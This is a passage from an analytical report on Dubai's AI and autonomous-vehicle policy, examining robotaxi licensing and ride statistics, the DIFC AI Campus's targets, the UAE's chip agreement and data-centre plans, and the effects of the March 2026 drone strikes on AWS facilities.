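Certification may involve a conflict of interest. Malik names one accredited certification body, Middle East Privacy, which also supplies companies with outsourced autonomous systems officers and works with Vanta. Malik does not say whether the company can certify a system whose officer it supplies. If it can, the certificate would be a much weaker independent check.

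The DIFC has proposed several changes to the rule, in a consultation that closed on 18 July 2026. According to Hadef & Partners' *AI and Data Privacy* (2026), the changes would add a design requirement for safety, which covers physical harm, and require autonomous systems officers to have more technical and regulatory expertise. A new Regulation 11 would let the commissioner recognise outside certification schemes. The DIFC had not yet enacted the changes in August, according to Noqta's *Dubai's DIFC Tightens AI Data Rules as Regulation 10 Enters Full Enforcement* (2026).

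The proposals also refer to systems with a physical form, which could soon matter for driverless taxis. Uber plans to extend its driverless service in Dubai to the DIFC, according to the Chinese business outlet Juchao WAVE (*中国无人出租车的迪拜热战*, 2026). Given the Careem decision, Regulation 10 may also apply to a company that picks up passengers there.

### The driverless vehicle law

Dubai began with a 2019 resolution that set the conditions for trial runs of autonomous vehicles, according to the UAE Government's *Use of autonomous vehicles* page. Pinsent Masons' *Dubai law promotes autonomous vehicle use on public roads* (2023) reports that Law No. 9 of 2023 then created a licensing system, which took effect on 13 July 2023. The law applies to fully automated vehicles and not to driver assistance such as lane control or automatic braking, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Dubai issues new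 law to regulate autonomous vehicles*.

Under the law, the RTA sets technical and safety standards, chooses the roads and areas where driverless vehicles may operate, and sets their speed limits, according to the Government of Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid issues law regulating operations of autonomous vehicles in Dubai*. The RTA has since adopted regulations with eight conditions for obtaining and renewing a licence, ten standards for vehicles and 14 duties for operators and agents. Gulf News' *RTA sets safety, licensing and operational standards for self-driving vehicles* reports that operators must keep vehicles within designated routes and zones and be able to regain control without delay if something goes wrong.

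After a crash, the operator must cover all the damage, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid issues law for operating autonomous vehicles in Dubai* (2023). This should help injured people, who can claim from one company without first finding out whether the software, a sensor or poor maintenance was to blame.

Liability is less simple for the companies. Gokulan (2026), in *No driver, no problem?*, describes a service in which Baidu supplies the technology, New Horizon Luxury Transport operates the cars and Uber's app finds the passengers. New Horizon would presumably pay for a crash, then try to recover the money from Baidu if the software had failed. An academic study, *The Legal Nature of the Operator's Liability*, calls the activity extremely complex because of such intertwined relationships. The cars also need cover from an insurer licensed in the UAE, and Juchao WAVE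 notes that a crash could lead to a suspension, a new inspection and higher premiums.

Fines under the law reach AED 50,000 (about $13,600), according to Khaleej Times' *Dubai*. That is very little for a company like Baidu or Uber. The RTA's control over licences and zones is probably a much stronger deterrent, since a company barred from a district earns nothing there.

### From test permits to paid rides

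Companies move through the system in stages. They test on designated roads, at first with a specialist on board, and later remove the specialist and begin to charge passengers. Juchao WAVE gives the dates for three Chinese companies:

| Company | Tests and supervised rides | Paid rides without a driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baidu (Apollo Go) | 50 cars on designated roads from August 2025 | March 2026 |
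| WeRide | Supervised trial service from December 2025 | 31 March 2026 |
| Pony.ai | Test permit in September 2025; tests without a specialist on board complete by April 2026 | None confirmed by late November 2026 |

Baidu first offered rides through its own app, in partnership with the Dubai Taxi Company, and joined Uber's platform in August. WeRide gets most of its passengers through Uber, and a local company, Tawasul, manages its cars. Pony.ai planned to start commercial service before the end of 2026, according to *Letter from Mideast* (Xia, 2026).

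Baidu went from its first 50 test cars to paid rides in only about seven months. A Baidu manager told Xia that "efficient regulation" in the UAE lets companies move faster. Baidu's experience in other cities may also have helped. The public accounts do not include the test results behind the RTA's decisions, so outsiders can't judge whether seven months was long enough.

### What the ride figures mean

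In 2016 Dubai set a goal of making 25% of trips smart or driverless by 2030. A 2025 strategy added a goal of 36% by 2040. These goals also cover the metro and buses, and Al Tamimi & Company's *Driverless Cars and Delivery Drones* describes the metro as the starting point of Dubai's driverless transport. Dubai could therefore make a lot of progress toward them with very few robotaxis.

The RTA published its main robotaxi figures on 19 August 2026. Al Bayan reports a fleet of 144 vehicles, 48 of them in active service, and about 50 rides a day. Since the launch, the cars had completed 7,613 passenger rides and driven more than 4 million km.

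So each active car carried passengers about once a day. WeRide reports 21 orders per car per day in China. The two services differ in prices, hours and areas, but those differences would have to be very large to account for the whole gap.

The distance averages about 525 km per ride. Trips within a few coastal districts are far shorter, so nearly all of the driving must have been testing, repositioning or other travel without passengers. The 4 million km therefore measures the software's driving experience on Dubai's roads and is almost useless for estimating how many people use the service.

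The RTA presents the figures as a sign of growing public trust, but the statement doesn't specify when the count of rides began. If it began with the paid driverless services at the end of March, the average was about 54 rides a day, slightly more than the August rate, which would mean no growth. If it also includes the supervised rides from December, the average was about 30 a day and the service grew.

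Juchao WAVE offers two possible explanations for the low numbers. The service's small zones and fixed pick-up and drop-off points may rule out too many useful trips. Or demand may be weak, with beach tourists trying a robotaxi once and few residents using one to get to work or the airport. Two-thirds of the fleet was not in active service, so a shortage of cars doesn't explain the low numbers. The limits on where the taxis can go are probably a good part of the reason, because a taxi that can't go to the airport or the office is of little use to most residents.

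Uber's plans should provide a better test. In November it said it would spend about $50 million over two years on driverless services in Dubai, including door pick-ups within approved zones and an extension to Downtown Dubai, Business Bay and the DIFC. If rides per car then rise sharply, the restrictions were the main problem, but if they stay near one a day, the main problem was weak demand.

The fleet has grown since August, but it is unclear by how much. Baidu reported for the third quarter that its Dubai fleet had doubled and its driverless area had expanded, but it did not give the number of cars. In late November, Juchao WAVE was still relying on the RTA's ride figures from August.

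Even a successful driverless taxi service would contribute only modestly to the 2030 goal, and trains would have to account for most of the driverless trips. Norton Rose Fulbright mentions a UAE target of around 4,000 autonomous vehicles by that year. If all of them worked in Dubai and matched WeRide's 21 rides a day, they would provide 84,000 rides a day. Dubai's public transport, taxis and shared vehicles carried an average of 1.9 million riders a day in the first half of 2026, excluding private cars.

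### Safety data

The RTA's August statement includes no figures for crashes, injuries or how often remote employees had to help a car. It reports 97% customer satisfaction, but passengers can enjoy a ride without noticing a near miss with a cyclist, and people who disliked the idea of a driverless car probably never booked one.

Gokulan reports that Baidu has logged more than 350 million km of autonomous driving worldwide, including over 240 million km without a driver, but again gives no crash rate. Cars must meet Uber's own safety guidelines to join its platform, but this requirement does not measure how they perform in Dubai.

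A useful record would list crashes and injuries per million km for each company, separate test driving from paid rides, and compare the results with ordinary taxis on the same roads. Four million km is too little driving to reveal much about fatal crashes, which are rare, but it should be enough to show whether minor collisions are unusually common. The RTA could publish the collision figures now.

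## Attracting AI companies and building data centres

The DIFC is also the centre of Dubai's effort to attract AI companies. In 2023 it announced the Dubai AI and Web 3.0 Campus, a cluster for companies in those fields. The campus was meant to focus on financial services, according to Dubai Media Office's *DIFC to build Dubai AI & Web 3.0 Campus*. It has since dropped Web3 from its name and now serves companies' AI needs more generally.

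Sheikh Hamdan opened the Dubai AI Campus in May 2024, as part of the blueprint's first phase. By then more than 75 companies had registered at the 10,000-square-foot site, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed inaugurates Dubai AI Campus cluster*. That is about 130 square feet per company. Startups there share desks, so this could be enough for a company of two or three people, but the site can't have held many larger teams.

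### What a company gets

A company on the campus can hold an AI licence, which allows it to do business in the DIFC but does not certify its AI systems. The DIFC began issuing AI and Web3 licences in 2023. They covered AI research and consultancy, as well as distributed ledgers, IT infrastructure and public networking, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai AI and Web 3.0 Campus introduces specialised licensing solutions*. In September 2024 Arif Amiri, chief executive of the DIFC Authority, announced the "Dubai AI Licence", which he called the first of its kind.

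The new licence differs little from what the DIFC already offered. According to the law firm BSA Law, the licence has the same subsidised fees as the DIFC's Innovation licence and a similar list of permitted activities. Neither licence allows a company to provide financial services, which need separate approval. Holders must follow Regulation 10 if their AI handles personal data.

The AI licence adds a place on the campus, with cloud credits, lower prices from some providers and access to AI hardware. At the opening, the DIFC named Amazon Web Services (AWS), HP, Microsoft, Oracle and Nvidia as partners and promised access to DGX systems, Nvidia's computers for training and running AI models. The discounts may matter more than the licence to a small startup that would otherwise rent this equipment at full price.

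The DIFC also introduces startups to investors, large companies and banks. Established businesses have had a separate programme since October 2023. It coaches executives, pairs the businesses with startups and gives them a lab for testing prototypes, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai AI and Web3 Campus aims to equip all businesses in Dubai*.

### Which targets the campus has met

In October 2026 the DIFC announced that the campus had beaten its original targets for companies and investment two years early. Sheikh Hamdan then approved new targets for 2030. Al Bayan reports the latest figures:

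| | Original target for 2028 | Reported in October 2026 | New target for 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | Over 500 | Over 500 | Over 1,000 |
| Investment | Over $300 million | Over AED 1 billion (about $272 million) | None reported |
| Jobs | Over 3,000 | Over 2,000 | Over 5,000 |

The campus has met the target for companies. It is less clear whether it has met the investment target of $300 million (about AED 1.1 billion), because the amount raised, "over AED 1 billion", could be slightly above or below that. The AED 1 billion came from private equity and venture capital funds, so the DIFC may also be counting money from other investors towards the target.

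Even if the campus met its investment target, the target was modest. Financial technology and innovation companies in the DIFC had raised over $615 million in 2022 alone, more than twice what the campus was supposed to attract in five years.

The campus hasn't yet met its target of 3,000 jobs by the end of 2028, but it probably will. It has added about 70 jobs a month since it opened and now needs fewer than 40 a month. The 2030 targets aren't especially ambitious either. The campus grew from 120 companies in September 2024 by about 15 a month until October 2026, and needs only about 10 a month to reach 1,000 by the end of 2030. To meet the 2030 jobs target, it needs to add about 60 jobs a month, slightly below its average so far.

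The campus expansion has progressed more slowly than the other targets. In 2023 the DIFC planned to enlarge it to 100,000 square feet within five years, but in October 2026 Sheikh Hamdan was still reviewing the architectural vision for the building. The building will be in the Zabeel District extension of the DIFC and will have space for AI hardware, secure development areas and laboratories where government bodies and companies can test AI before using it widely.

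### What counts as an AI company

The original target covered both AI and Web3 companies. The October 2026 announcement describes all 500 as specialised AI companies, although BSA Law says the AI licence is also open to some Web3 businesses. The total might therefore include blockchain companies with little AI in their products.

Some of the 500 may also have been in Dubai already. The DIFC Innovation Hub had over 1,000 startups when the campus opened inside it. Since the two licences cost the same, a startup that used AI had little reason not to choose the one with cheaper computing. If it was already in Dubai, its registration would add a company to the campus but not to the emirate. The DIFC could settle the question by publishing how many companies are new to Dubai and how many are still trading a year after they registered.

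The campus averages about four jobs and AED 2 million (about $545,000) of investment per company, although a few large funding rounds could account for most of the money. These numbers are normal for young startups, and small companies sometimes grow quickly, but 500 of them are not equivalent to one frontier laboratory, a company that trains the most capable AI models.

Dubai Media Office reported that OpenAI, Google and Meta took part in Dubai AI Week in 2025, but a company can send speakers to a conference without employing anyone in the city. A partnership with the campus doesn't show that a company does research there either, since the partners named at the opening mostly provide hardware and cloud services. If a frontier laboratory does have staff in Dubai, the type of work they do matters, because a sales team helps local companies use AI, whereas a research team would bring the skills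 to build it. The campus's figure of 2,000 jobs doesn't separate sales from research.

### AI Week, the academy and the festival

DCAI held the first Dubai AI Week from 21 to 25 April 2025. It had more than 30,000 participants and produced over 30 partnerships, initiatives and agreements, according to Dubai Media Office's *Second edition of Dubai AI Week 2026 to take place*. These totals are weak evidence of lasting effects, because a conference agreement may lead to a large contract or to nothing.

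The most concrete result is the Dubai AI Academy, which Sheikh Hamdan launched during the week. The academy is part of the AI Campus and is meant to train 10,000 people. Its partners include Oxford University's Saïd Business School, the online education company Udacity and the Minerva Project. Its first courses were "AI for Civil Service" and "Leadership in the Age of AI". Dubai Protocol's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches Dubai AI Academy* (2025) lists the topics as finding uses for AI, building it into business strategy and applying it ethically.

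So the academy started with managers and officials, not engineers. That could help departments decide which systems to buy and judge whether they work, but it won't do much for a startup that needs people to build models. Middle East AI News' *Dubai AI Festival to take place during Dubai AI Week 2026* gives 2030 as the deadline for the 10,000 and calls them AI professionals, while the launch announcement called them "emerging and experienced leaders". Neither account gives the length of the courses or the requirements for passing, so the 10,000 could include people with very different amounts of training.

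After the first AI Week, Sheikh Hamdan called for a second in April 2026, with all its targets doubled. DCAI scheduled it for 6–9 April. The war with Iran began at the end of February, and in March The National (2026) reported that organisers had postponed several events in the UAE because of Iranian attacks.

The second AI Week almost certainly did not take place in April as planned. Its main business event, the Dubai AI Festival, moved to October. The Dubai Future Foundation then combined AI Week with its other events in a new Dubai Future Week, according to Entrepreneur's *Sheikh Hamdan Announces Dubai Future Week for November 2026*. Dubai Future Week began on 18 November 2026, and Emarat Al Youm reported that it included an international AI competition. AI Week was therefore part of a broader event that year, rather than the doubled edition Sheikh Hamdan had wanted.

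The Dubai AI Festival, a separate event, is mainly a trade fair for companies and investors. The AI Campus organises it with the office of the federal AI minister. The first festival drew more than 6,800 delegates in September 2024, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai AI & Web3 Festival Attracts 6,800 Visitors from over 100 Countries*. DIFC's *2026 Dubai AI Festival to surge in scale* (2025) announced the third for 7–8 April 2026, but the DIFC held it on 26–27 October. Al Bayan put attendance at over 20,000, but published that figure on the first day, so it was probably an estimate or a count of registrations.

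### The chip agreement and the Abu Dhabi campus

AI companies also need data centres, and the 2024 blueprint promised land for them in Dubai, but the UAE's largest project is in Abu Dhabi. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, Emirati leaders presented plans for a data centre complex that would use 5 gigawatts of power. The original design was a single campus of 10 square miles, according to the Reuters report *Exclusive-UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Cornwell, Ayyub and Azhari, 2026). G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project.

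The complex depends on American chips, which the UAE could not buy freely. Its agreement with the United States gave it access to Nvidia's AI chips and other advanced technology. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. By September 2026 the Trump administration had given the UAE the same access to top AI chips as European countries, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026).

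The promise about China has evidently not kept Chinese AI companies out of Dubai. Baidu and WeRide run driverless taxis there, and Sheikh Hamdan visited Alibaba Cloud's stand at the October festival. The promise may apply only to G42 or to the data centres that receive American chips. If the promise is as broad as Cornwell and colleagues' description suggests, Dubai's openness to Chinese companies could become a problem for the agreement.

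Access to chips also doesn't guarantee customers. Officials had said OpenAI would be the first tenant and eventually take 20% of the complex, about 1 gigawatt. It had still not signed a lease by September 2026, according to the Journal's sources. The war has surely made the decision harder, but it can't be the only reason for the delay, because OpenAI had already gone nine months without signing when the war began.

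Dubai's companies could benefit from the complex even though it is in Abu Dhabi, about 130 km away. A signal in a fibre-optic cable covers that distance in under a millisecond, so a Dubai hospital could run an AI model there with no noticeable delay while keeping its patients' data in the country. How much Dubai gains will depend mostly on price and on how much capacity is left for local customers, since the UAE also wants to process data for the rest of the world.

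Dubai's own AI Campus is far smaller. Its planned building has a floor area of 100,000 square feet, whereas the original Abu Dhabi site covered nearly 280 million square feet of land. TradeArabia's *Dubai AI Campus to build new 100,000-sq-ft facility in DIFC* describes the building's hardware as "GPU-ready", meaning it can take the processors used for AI. That should be enough for startups to develop and test products, but a company would have to train a frontier model elsewhere.

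### The March 2026 strikes

At the start of March 2026, Iranian drones hit several AWS data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

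AWS divides its UAE region into three availability zones, which are groups of data centres kept separate so that a fire or power cut in one doesn't stop the others. Customers choose whether to keep their data in one zone or copy it to another, which usually costs more. On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the three zones. The loss was worse in Bahrain, where the damage affected several zones and was more than Amazon's multi-zone services were designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

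The Journal and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* both place the damaged UAE facility in Abu Dhabi. The strikes also affected other UAE zones, so some of the damage may have been in another emirate. A photograph in Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) shows explosions in Dubai in March, but that doesn't mean an AWS building there was hit.

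For a customer in Dubai, the number of copies of its data mattered more than the location of the data centre. A startup on the AI Campus could have lost its database because of a fire in Abu Dhabi. Amazon said "most customers" had been able to restart in other regions from backups or from data they could still reach. It did not name the rest, so its statement doesn't show which services in Dubai stopped working or permanently lost data.

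The strikes exposed a weakness in the usual advice to keep a backup in another zone. This protects against accidents, which are unlikely to affect two zones at once, but an attacker can hit several on purpose. A backup in a nearby country may not be enough either. Bahrain would have been a natural choice for a company in the UAE, but data kept only in the lost UAE zone and in Bahrain would presumably be gone.

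The safest copy is therefore outside the Gulf. That is easy for a game developer, but harder for a bank or government department that has to keep some of its data in the UAE. Those organisations need several sites inside the country, preferably run by different companies, and perhaps an encrypted copy abroad if the rules allow.

### What has changed since

The UAE is now reconsidering where to build. Cornwell and colleagues report that the 5-gigawatt project will probably become a network of data centres across the country. The authorities are also considering air defences and putting some of the buildings underground. These were still plans in September, and the information came from anonymous sources.

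Spreading the project out might bring part of it to Dubai, though it is unclear from the sources which emirates would get sites. A network is harder to destroy than one campus because a single strike would take out less of its capacity. But every site would be within range of Iranian drones, and each would need its own power supply, cooling and protection. Training one large model across distant sites is harder than training it in one place, so a network may suit companies that run models for customers better than companies that train them.

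Amazon has not left. It said in September that it was replacing the damaged equipment and would give an update on its services "in the coming months", and it had a stand at the Dubai AI Festival in October. However, it had told customers to move their data to other regions and had given no date for finishing the repairs. Some may not move back even after the repairs are finished.

The strikes don't seem to have stopped small companies from joining the AI Campus, which passed 500 members the same year. A startup with four employees can store its data in Europe and keep its office in Dubai. But a company building a data centre has to commit billions of dollars to one site for many years, so the risk of another war matters far more to it.
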